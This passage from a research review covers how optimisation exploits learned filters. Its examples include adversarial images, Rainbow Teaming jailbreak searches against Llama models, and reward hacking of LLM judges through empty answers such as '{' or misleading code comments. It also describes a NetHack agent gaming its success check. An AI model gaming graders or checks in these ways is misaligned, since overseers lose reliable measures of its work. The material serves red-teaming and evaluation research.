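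Borji (2026) partly tests the hypothesis in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The attack starts from an image that the network labels correctly and distorts it heavily while preserving the network's label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network kept the right label at close to 100% confidence. An independently trained network, which Borji used as a stand-in for human viewers, labeled only 48.5% of the distorted images correctly. The results of a pilot study with people were consistent with this, but it had only five participants.

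Detectors based on the attacked network's confidence, or on a related "energy" score, caught none of these images. A detector that measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images caught all of them. This fits the hypothesis, because that distance is a rough substitute for p(X). But once Borji adapted the attack to the detector, the attack evaded detection and was no less successful.

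### Newer models

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and on two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They also introduced a much simpler attack, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes, and the column headings give the number of images tried per class.

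| Classifier | CPPN (2,000) | CPPN (50,000) | Direct (8,000) | Direct (50,000) | SPOOF (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

AlexNet had resisted static mostly because the search made too few tries. With about six times as many, the median confidence rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. ViT-B/16, the newest design of the three, was the easiest to fool with static. SPOOF typically changed less than 4% of the picture. Some classes were resistant despite the high medians, and SPOOF's mean confidence on AlexNet was only 75.42%.

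Retraining with an extra class protected classifiers less in Gupta and colleagues' experiments than it had in 2014. Against CPPN images, the median fell from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet and rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50. The one clear success was ResNet-50 against static, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. Much of the difference from 2014 may be because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, while the 2014 experiment trained a whole new network. With three times as many tries, SPOOF still reached a median of at least 97% on all three retrained classifiers.

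*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the same pixel-by-pixel method to newer models called encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can compare images by comparing their embeddings. OpenCLIP also does this for text, so it can be used to filter or search images by how well they match a phrase. DINOv3, from 2025, handles only images.

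The attack started from a white picture and counted as a success if the result matched its target better than any of 999 other targets. With ImageNet class names as targets, it succeeded on OpenCLIP 94.1% of the time after changing an average of 0.29% of the colour values. The median similarity to the target phrase was 0.335, compared with 0.272 for real photographs of the class. On DINOv3, where the target was the average embedding of a class's photographs, it succeeded 85.8% of the time. It succeeded less often on larger versions of DINOv3, but still reached 72.5% of targets on the largest one tested. Pictures with the same number of random dots did little better than chance.

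These images depend heavily on the exact model. Only 0.6% of those made for OpenCLIP worked on DINOv3, and 1.1% worked on another version of OpenCLIP. Gupta and colleagues also found that mild JPEG compression or slight cropping sharply reduced their success rate.

That may overstate how much compression would protect a filter, because the images were compressed only after the search had finished, so the search never had to produce images that survived compression. When Borji ran the distortion attack against classifiers that first compressed, blurred or resized the image, it succeeded as often as it had without those steps. However, Borji's attack had access to the network's internals, while a search that receives only a score does not.

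In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found images that each score highly for a wide range of prompts, though people see them as meaningless or unrelated to the prompts. They also proposed a way to detect these images automatically.

Some recent vision models still accept such images. The evidence comes from classifiers and encoders that anyone can download, and it doesn't settle whether multimodal chat models would accept them too.

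### What the archive contributed

These experiments show that classifiers can be badly wrong far from their training data. They don't show that novelty pressure leads a search there, because they all rewarded the classifier's confidence or similarity score directly, as red-teaming does.

Diversity did not cause the fooling. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results as MAP-Elites, although they don't show the data. They also reached 99.99% confidence with gradient ascent, which uses the network's weights to work out how to change the pixels. SPOOF, which has no archive, did at least as well as the evolutionary attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with the same number of tries.

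The 2014 archive put hardly any pressure on the search to find novel images. In MAP-Elites, that pressure comes from empty cells, but the classifier gives every image some confidence for every class, so the first image filled all the cells. After that, an image could enter the archive only if the classifier gave it higher confidence for some class than the image already stored there.

An archive can still help a search get past dead ends. *AI-GAs* (2019) reports that "goal switching", in which a picture that evolved in one cell takes over another, was essential in companion work on evolving recognisable images. This is consistent with the finding about single classes, since an archive can make a search more effective without causing the classifier's errors.

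Rewarding a classifier's confidence can also produce recognisable objects. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune used a similar loop to evolve three-dimensional objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so an object that got 10% from one angle could score at most 10% overall. Many of the results were recognisable, and a user study found a link between the classifier's confidence and how well people recognised the objects. The six views may have helped by ruling out patterns that work from only one angle, but a comparison with the 2014 images can't show whether they did, because the classifier and the encoding also differed.

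## Rainbow Teaming and the classifier used as its score

Rainbow Teaming is an automated search for prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers. It involves two learned filters. The first is the model under attack, which its developers trained to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful answer means this filter failed. The second is the grader, which classifies answers as harmful or safe. The grader is normally a judge, a language model that compares two answers. In one experiment, researchers replaced the judge with a guard model's score, and the search exploited the guard model's errors.

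*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to this task. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that developers used the method to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### How the search works

The archive is a 10 by 10 grid. One axis is the kind of harm a prompt asks for, the other is the style of its wording, and each cell holds one prompt. A language model called the mutator rewrites prompts, and the target is the model under attack. Each iteration has five steps:

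1. Draw a stored prompt at random as the parent, and choose a different cell for its child. The choice favours cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. The mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new cell's kind of harm and once to fit its style.
3. Discard the child if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target answers the child.
5. The judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt got. If the child's answer is more harmful, the child takes the cell.

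The judge votes four times, twice with the answers in each order, because the order can influence its choice.

Ordinary MAP-Elites measures a child's features to find its cell. Rainbow Teaming fixes the cell in advance, so it needs no classifier to sort the prompts, but it doesn't check that a child fits its cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons for two reasons. Earlier work had found that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one. Grades also seemed more open to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. In addition, a score on a fixed scale has a maximum, and once a search reaches it, the score no longer shows which candidates are better.

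A run lasted 2,000 iterations, usually with 16 prompts in each, so the mutator generated about 32,000 prompts to fill 100 cells.

### Results from 2024 and newer models

GPT-4 graded the finished archives. It labeled the answers unsafe for about 92% of the prompts given to Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and for 98% of those given to Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. For larger versions of Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, the figure was at least 90%.

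These figures are for open models released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model of the time, also gave at least one unsafe answer in four tries to 48% of the prompts evolved against Llama 2 and 66% of those evolved against Llama 3, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran Rainbow Teaming on three somewhat newer models. They used a grid of 154 cells and had other models assign each prompt to a cell. Rainbow Teaming filled 40% of the cells for Llama 3.1 8B, 46% for Qwen2.5 7B and 66% for Gemma 2 9B. The average probability of "unsafe" in the filled cells was about 0.52 for Llama and Gemma and 0.85 for Qwen.

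This suggests that assigning cells in advance can overstate an archive's variety. It doesn't show that the newer models are safer, because the grid, the starting prompts and the grading all differed. Wang and colleagues also took prompts evolved against Gemma 2 9B and tested them on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. The prompts from their own method transferred best. None of these models is at the frontier in late 2026, so a success rate of 92% may not hold for current systems.

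The measured success rate also depends on the grader. Samvelyan and colleagues used the search to produce 1,000 prompts for JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, and the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. Rainbow Teaming scored higher with both graders than PAIR, an older method in which a language model repeatedly refines a prompt for one request. This ranking is therefore more trustworthy than either count.

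### Replacing the judge with Llama Guard

Llama Guard can return the probability that an answer is unsafe. To test their choice of a judge that compares answers, Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search with this probability as the score instead. A child prompt replaced the current prompt in a cell if its answer had a higher probability of being unsafe. Both versions targeted Llama 2-chat 7B.

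The new version found more successful prompts than the original according to Llama Guard's labels, but fewer according to GPT-4's. Samvelyan and colleagues also read the new version's prompts and thought they were worse. They concluded that the search had overfitted to Llama Guard's scores, a sign of reward hacking. They plot the differences without stating their size. The experiment used different starting prompts and slightly different mutator instructions from the main runs, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 92% from those runs.

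Updates to the archive soon became rare as well. Suppose a cell's current prompt gets an answer that scores 0.6. A child prompt that scores 0.8 can replace it, and one that scores 0.99 can replace that. But once a prompt scores 1.0, no other can replace it, even one that draws a far more harmful answer. A comparison has no such ceiling, and the original version kept updating its archive after successful prompts had filled it.

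Frequent updates don't prove that the archive is improving. A judge that ranks answer A above B, B above C and C above A could keep replacing prompts forever without improving the archive. GPT-4's labels are better evidence of improvement in the original version, because GPT-4 had no part in choosing the prompts.

The experiment replaced a comparison with a score, and it also replaced the judge, a version of Llama 2 70B, with Llama Guard. A run in which Llama 2 70B gave scores would have helped to separate the effects of these two changes. The result shows that Llama Guard's score was a poor one to optimize, but it doesn't establish that comparisons are always safer.

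Rainbow Teaming had less control over its classifier's input than the image searches, which could set every pixel. It could change the answers that Llama Guard graded only by changing the prompts given to the target model. It still found answers on which Llama Guard and GPT-4 disagreed.

### False alarms rather than misses

The search in this experiment looked for answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, so the errors it could exploit were false alarms. If Llama Guard served as a safety filter, the dangerous errors would be misses, and a search for them would keep the answers that Llama Guard labelled safe.

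A guard model that is easy to push towards "unsafe" may be hard to push towards "safe". For example, if a model flags any text containing certain alarming words, adding one to a harmless text is easy, but writing harmful instructions without any of them could be difficult. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a search can exploit a guard model's errors, but it doesn't measure how many harmful texts labelled "safe" a search would find.

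A check against human labels gives some idea of both errors. Four of the researchers labelled 100 answers drawn from several archives. On average they called 70 of them unsafe, while Llama Guard called 77 unsafe and agreed with a given person on 78. Those three figures determine the rest of this table:

| | Llama Guard: unsafe | Llama Guard: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 62.5 | 7.5 (misses) | 70 |
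| Person: safe | 14.5 (false alarms) | 15.5 | 30 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Llama Guard missed about 11% of the answers that people called unsafe and flagged about 48% of those they called safe. Some of these errors reflect borderline answers, since the four people agreed only 83% of the time. The answers also came from prompts selected to draw out harmful answers, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text. Still, the 11% miss rate is well above the 1% that the constructed example assumed for familiar candidates, even though nobody had searched for these misses.

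False alarms distort the results more when real successes are scarce. Samvelyan and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2-chat 7B whose system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) stressed safety. The success rate measured by GPT-4 fell from 92% to 51%, but the rate measured by Llama Guard fell only from 95% to 74%, plausibly because the second archive contained more safe answers for Llama Guard to flag wrongly.

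A separate cybersecurity experiment produced the same kind of error. The search used an automatic grader to select prompts that led to malicious code or help with attacks, and the same grading method then counted every prompt in the final archives as a success. Human experts accepted 94% and 92% of the prompts as successes for two of the four targets, but only 80% for the other two.

### Diversity helped and hindered the search

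Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with two simpler searches. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other used prompts stored in the archive as parents but kept each child in its parent's cell. Rainbow Teaming had a higher success rate than both, so prompts that worked in one cell were useful parents for prompts in others. This fits the argument that a missed candidate can lead to further misses.

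The archive also helped in a search for trivia questions that a small model answers wrongly and a larger one answers correctly. The search filled 97% of the cells when it reused stored questions, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. Reusing questions also led to higher scores and less repetition.

Self-BLEU is a common measure of repetition. BLEU measures what share of the short runs of words in one text also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU calculates this for each text in a collection, using the other texts as references, and averages the results. For example, "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat up" each have three pairs of neighbouring words, two of which appear in the other sentence, so the overlap in pairs is two thirds. The full measure combines runs of several lengths. A score near 0 means the texts share little wording, and a score of 1 means they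 repeat one another.

In the trivia experiment, reusing stored questions gave a self-BLEU of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for writing questions from scratch. A lower self-BLEU means the questions are less alike, so an archive can make the results more varied as well as better.

The step that discards children too similar to their parents rejected about 24% of the mutated prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the success rate by GPT-4's labels rose from 92% to 99%, but the search copied effective prompts into many cells with few changes. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and a standard compression program could shrink the archive to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third with the step in place.

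The similarity rule, a mild form of novelty pressure, made the search slightly worse at getting harmful answers. This is expected when a search is already rewarded for harm, because the rule stops it from reusing its best prompts. But the rule also made the successful prompts more varied, and 92 varied failures are probably more useful for repairing a model than 99 similar ones.

Like the image experiments, all of these searches rewarded success directly, so the comparisons don't show what novelty pressure does by itself.

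### Repairing the target and searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues used the prompts to make Llama 2-chat 7B safer. They ran the search 15 times, which gave 1,500 prompts, and had a larger Llama model write safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs. They then fine-tuned the 7B model, continuing its training on these examples, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three runs.

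By GPT-4's labels, the attack success rate on the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to 0%, so the repair carried over to a different attack method. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point, and an automatic measure of helpfulness barely changed. These tests don't directly measure how often the repaired model refused harmless requests.

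A new search against the repaired model reached 39%. The held-out prompts had come from searches against the original model, so they tested whether the repair covered the kinds of failure already found there. The new search could adapt to the repaired model and look for its remaining failures. The 39% figure is more relevant to an open-ended system, which keeps searching after the developers update the filter.

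Fine-tuning still cut the attack success rate by more than half for the same number of iterations. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and fine-tuning would help further, but they report only one round. More rounds may not be enough, since 15 rounds of retraining didn't protect the image classifier for digits.

### Later attackers and their graders

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took a different approach to getting varied attacks. They had a language model generate many specific goals, then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Their target was GPT-4 Turbo.

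In the experiments on harmful answers, half of the reward for success came from a general moderation classifier and half from a grader that checked for the specific goal. The attacker also earned reward for staying close to an example of the goal. Some versions made a series of attempts and earned reward for making each one different from the earlier ones. In the table, a higher diversity figure means the attacks were less alike.

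| What earned the reward | Diversity | Success by moderation classifier | Success at the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier only | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Moderation, plus difference from earlier batches | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Moderation, goal and closeness to the example | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| The same, plus difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, counting only differences in style | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

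The attackers learned to score well on the moderation classifier and largely ignored the goal. Averaging the two grades made this possible. An answer that scored 0.9 for moderation and 0 for the goal averaged 0.45, more than an answer that scored 0.4 on both. In a separate experiment that measured success only with the goal grader, the attackers reached their specific goals in 32% to 42% of attempts.

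Rewarding difference from earlier attempts raised diversity and only slightly lowered the success rate measured by the moderation classifier, but the success rate at the specific goal fell from 15% to 3%. Part of that drop may be due to the design, which counted closeness to the example only for the first attempt in each series. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could also exploit the measure of novelty by adding arbitrary text to increase its measured diversity, so they penalized long prompts. The second attacker in the table produced attacks that looked fairly uniform to people despite their measured diversity.

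The classifier may be right to give a high moderation score to an answer that misses the intended goal, since the answer may be harmful in some other way. But Beutel and colleagues warn that automated red-teaming can count an attack as successful when it has found a weakness in the grader instead of the target, which they call an open problem.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless went back to scoring with a guard model. Their method trains several attackers and stores varied prompts in a MAP-Elites grid, using Llama Guard 3's probability of "unsafe" as the measure of harm. On three models, it filled 96% to 98% of the cells, compared with 40% to 66% for Rainbow Teaming. However, the same guard model supplied the training reward and graded the results, so higher scores could reflect more harmful answers, more false alarms, or both.

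The researchers checked their results with an independent model, but it reclassified only the style of each prompt and left the harm scores unchanged. The method kept its lead over the other trained attackers, which supports the claim about variety but doesn't test whether Llama Guard 3 judged harm correctly. The limitation they state also concerns style, because errors by the commercial model used to judge it are hard to diagnose.

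One of the paper's examples looks like a false alarm. It scored 0.998, although the answer begins as an ordinary plan for a children's workshop on creativity and social media. The guard model scores the prompt and answer together, so the high score may have come from the prompt, which was garbled and mentioned adult content. The paper prints only the beginning of the answer, so the rest could be worse. Rainbow Teaming's judge is given only the answers, so this kind of error can't occur in its comparisons.

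In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2026) checked a grader's decisions by hand. They used reinforcement learning, without a quality-diversity archive, to train an attacker against financial-services guardrails, which are filters around a language model. The grader was Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than the graders in the Rainbow Teaming experiments.

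The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successful even though its own explanations suggested that the target had done something other than the intended violation. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that none had achieved its goal. Because the team selected suspicious cases, this result doesn't measure the judge's overall error rate, but it does show that a recent and capable model can count an attack as successful when the target failed in a different way from the one intended.

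Some false successes involve no error by the filter. In one task, the attacker had to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector. If it left the data out, the detector would correctly find nothing, but a poorly designed scoring rule would record a miss. Liu and colleagues therefore reward an attempt only if it contains the data. They also exclude attempts in which the target or the grader breaks down.

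A replacement judge, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 known false successes. Laya, a smaller model, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of test cases before training on Opus's labels and 92.3% after. But that kind of training can also teach a model to copy the judge's mistakes, and Liu and colleagues didn't test Laya on the 274 cases.

They add that a false success doesn't prove the attacker has learned to exploit the grader, because a grader can also misjudge attacks that weren't adapted to it. Showing that the attacker had learned this would require evidence that such errors became more common during training, which they didn't measure.

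## Language-model judges and the flaws a search finds first

Rainbow Teaming fixes each prompt's cell in advance. Other searches use a language model to assign each candidate to a cell, and the model's mistakes then distort which candidates count as new. *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of this kind for Python programming puzzles.

### Puzzles that influenced their own labels

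Each puzzle is a short test program, stored with a solution that passes it. The archive sorts puzzles by ten skills that a solver may need, such as recursion or string manipulation. A puzzle either needs a skill or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. The search repeats five steps:

1. Pick one of the 1,024 skill combinations at random as the target.
2. Choose three example puzzles whose labels are close to the target, two from the search's own output and one from an existing collection.
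3. Show them to a language model (GPT-3.5) and ask for a new puzzle and solution that would get the target labels.
4. Run the solution in Python, and discard the pair if it fails the puzzle's test.
5. Ask the language model which skills the puzzle needs, and store it in the matching cell.

A puzzle that misses its target is still useful to the search if it is valid and lands in a new cell.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a case in which the archive started with only three puzzles. The generator began to put a comment above its code that listed advanced skills as required, even when the code was simple and didn't involve them. The labeller repeated the skills listed in the comment. Most of the cells filled up, so the archive looked varied when it wasn't.

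The prompt asked for a puzzle that would get certain labels, and naming the skills in a comment is a natural way to respond. That is a more ordinary explanation than lying, the term Dharna and colleagues use. The search never changed the generator's weights, so the comments probably spread through the archive, where stored puzzles containing them became examples for later ones.

This example fits the argument about novelty more closely than the image and red-teaming experiments did, because the search rewarded new cells and had no separate score for convincing the labeller. But a false label could make a puzzle count as new, so the search directly favoured the labeller's errors. If a model other than the safety filter assigned the cells, the search wouldn't favour the filter's errors in the same way. The account is also anecdotal and gives no error rates.

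The Python check kept working, since a comment can't change the result of running the code. The fix was to show the labeller only the solution code, without the generator's comments. A safety filter for programs could do the same, so that a comment such as "deletes only temporary files" never reaches it. This is harder when the candidate is prose, because what it does is hard to separate from what it claims.

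For the published experiments, Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 puzzles by hand and found the model's labels reliable for most skills, though it often missed some, such as the use of stacks and queues. They also measured variety with three models that weren't used for labelling. ACES produced the most varied puzzles on two of the three measures, so its diversity wasn't only in the labels.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model to score the quality of creative texts in a diversity search. People's ratings generally rose with the model's scores, but texts from some search methods showed more signs of reward hacking than those from others. A judge's scores can therefore agree with human ratings in general but be unreliable for a particular search.

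### Predicting which flaw comes first

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a search won't necessarily use the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a language model, which they call the policy, would exploit first when trained with a judge's verdicts as its only reward. The judge accepted or rejected the policy's answers to mathematics problems by comparing each one with a reference answer.

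Some judges accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind. They call the share of such answers that a judge accepts its false-positive rate, because acceptance is the positive verdict. Below, it is called the miss rate, as it would be for a safety filter, because in both cases a bad candidate gets through.

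Their prediction rests on a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N · p · m

N is the number of answers the policy produces per training step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern, and m is the judge's miss rate for that pattern. Exposure is Npm, the expected number of wrongly accepted answers per step. The expected number of unsafe passes is also frequency times miss rate.

In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers claimed that an "advanced algorithm" had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted 61% of these. Another 0.59% claimed that the answer could be proven from theorems, and the judge accepted 90%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were about 3.3 and 1.4 accepted answers per step. The policy exploited the "advanced algorithm" claim first, although the judge accepted the theorem claim at a higher rate.

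The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that almost never produced these patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

The experiment had 36 main runs and seven judges. Four judges each graded answers from all three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. The other three judges each graded all three versions on hard problems only, for nine runs. The remaining three runs were controls without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct but gave the policy no reward. A pattern counted as exploited when there was a rise of at least five percentage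 points, in two tests in a row, in the share of test answers that followed the pattern, were wrong, and fooled the judge.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The AUC in the table measures how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUC |
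|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Miss rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest miss rate nor the highest frequency. The miss rate alone is a good predictor of which patterns are dangerous (AUC 0.937), but it does not reliably predict which one comes first.

Part of this result is almost true by definition, because a policy can only learn from answers that earn a reward, and exposure is the rate at which a pattern earns them. But the rates change during training, so the initial rate didn't have to predict which pattern the policy would end up exploiting. On average, the time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and the patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began.

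Overall accuracy was a misleading guide to a judge's safety. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three hard-problem runs and the other in only one.

The heavy planting is an obvious weakness, because the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would win and either the miss rate or the frequency predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The pattern predicted by exposure won in all six runs.

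In three of those six runs, the other pattern later replaced the winner, and each time the judge accepted the replacement more often. Once nearly every answer follows the winning pattern, following it no longer gives an above-average score, so only a pattern with a higher miss rate can spread. The miss rate may therefore matter more in longer searches.

Four further runs each tested a patch, a rule that blocked one pattern. In every run, the policy still exploited either the original winner or another pattern. Two of the runs blocked the original winner, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs.

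### Why easy problems were safe

The policy did not exploit any pattern on easy problems, even one with an exposure of 9.4, although an exposure of 1.92 had been enough on hard problems. The difference probably comes from the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with other answers to the same problem.

In this study, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem. GRPO takes an answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, an accepted answer has the advantage

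√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, a lone "{", that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six answers, including the "{", its advantage is about 0.5. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A fake answer that the judge accepted therefore got about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

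An archive has no group average, but competition for cells could have a similar effect by leaving fakes in the cells that genuine candidates rarely fill. The study didn't test this.

### What novelty pressure might add

The search can't exploit a flaw that it never samples. In one run without planted patterns, the policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800, about one every 60 steps, and exploited none of them. The original model had produced 19 in 174,760. Even if a judge had accepted them all, the exposure would have been under 0.03, roughly 70 times too low to produce the exploitation seen in the planted runs.

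Novelty pressure could raise that rate. A lone "{" is very different from a page of algebra, so a reward for unusual answers would favour it at first. This is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with planted patterns and no novelty reward. The novelty reward for answers like "{" also shrinks once the archive holds a few of them, so novelty pressure might spread a policy's answers over many of the judge's flaws so that no single flaw dominates.

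Far fewer fakes can harm an archive than a policy, because an archive keeps a candidate after a single acceptance, while the policies needed hundreds of rewarded examples to learn a pattern. At the original model's rate, 10,000 proposals would contain about one empty answer. If the judge accepted 60% of such answers, the chance of at least one entering the archive would be nearly half, even without novelty pressure.

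The experiments with exploration bonuses leave the question open. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that searches documents received a small bonus when it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training without the bonus expanded the model's abilities more, although a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at 700 of 1,000 steps. The main reward required an exact match with the right answer, so there was no fallible judge to exploit.

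Designers of novelty bonuses anticipate the problem. *CDE* (2025) warns that an unlimited bonus for surprising answers can reward bad ones, so it caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only if the answer is correct. Both rules work well if the check for correctness is reliable, but if a judge wrongly accepts "{", that answer receives the ordinary reward and also qualifies for the bonus. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

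Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in the computer game NetHack that better supports the inference. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. To encourage exploration, the researchers added a reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, but it did so by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. During a hallucination, monsters change their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

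Earlier algorithms hadn't found this loophole in the same environment. The researchers suspected that the added reward had led the agent to rarer parts of the game. That would fit the exposure argument, since the flaw was already there and only the chance of reaching it had changed. But this case differs from novelty search against a learned judge, because the added reward was for apparent progress and the faulty check was ordinary code.

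### Do stronger judges resist?

If capable models make fewer mistakes, a better judge might solve the problem. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on an arithmetic puzzle, using a fixed copy of the same model to judge the answers without a reference solution. With three of the four judging prompts, the trained model learned to get wrong answers accepted. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training went about as well as with an exact checker.

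Simonds and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge another model's solutions to integration problems. The other model's score rose from 50% to 67%, and they report that GPT-4o resisted exploitation under various prompts. They suggest that judges may improve faster than models' ability to exploit them, but leave the question open.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's strength. The small judge failed on arithmetic puzzles, but it too gave a usable reward on integration problems, with error rates of about 10%. The GPT-4o run also ended early, while scores were still rising, because of its cost, so exploitation could have appeared later. As another safeguard, the judges received only the text inside the answer tags, much like the ACES labeller after its repair.

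Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that larger and commercial models also accept empty answers. They started investigating after a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to phrases such as "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting. They then tried ten short strings, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to five sets of questions, with judges that had the reference answers.

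| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one string on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

GPT-4o accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 35.9% of grade-school arithmetic problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it for 57.7% of harder mathematics problems but for none of the questions in a mixed-subject set. Larger models weren't reliably better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced low error and good judgment, while those with 32 and 72 billion did worse on the empty answers.

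These results are compatible with GPT-4o's good performance in training. A policy that always writes out an integral never submits a blank space, so training almost never exposes the flaw. GPT-4o may have performed well partly because the policy didn't produce the answers it misjudges.

A judge's miss rate also depends on its prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted each of the ten strings on at most 22.2% of the harder mathematics problems. Yet Lyu and colleagues, using a different prompt that also left out the question, found that the same 7B model accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their problems. Researchers therefore need to measure a judge's miss rate with the exact prompt that the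 search will use.

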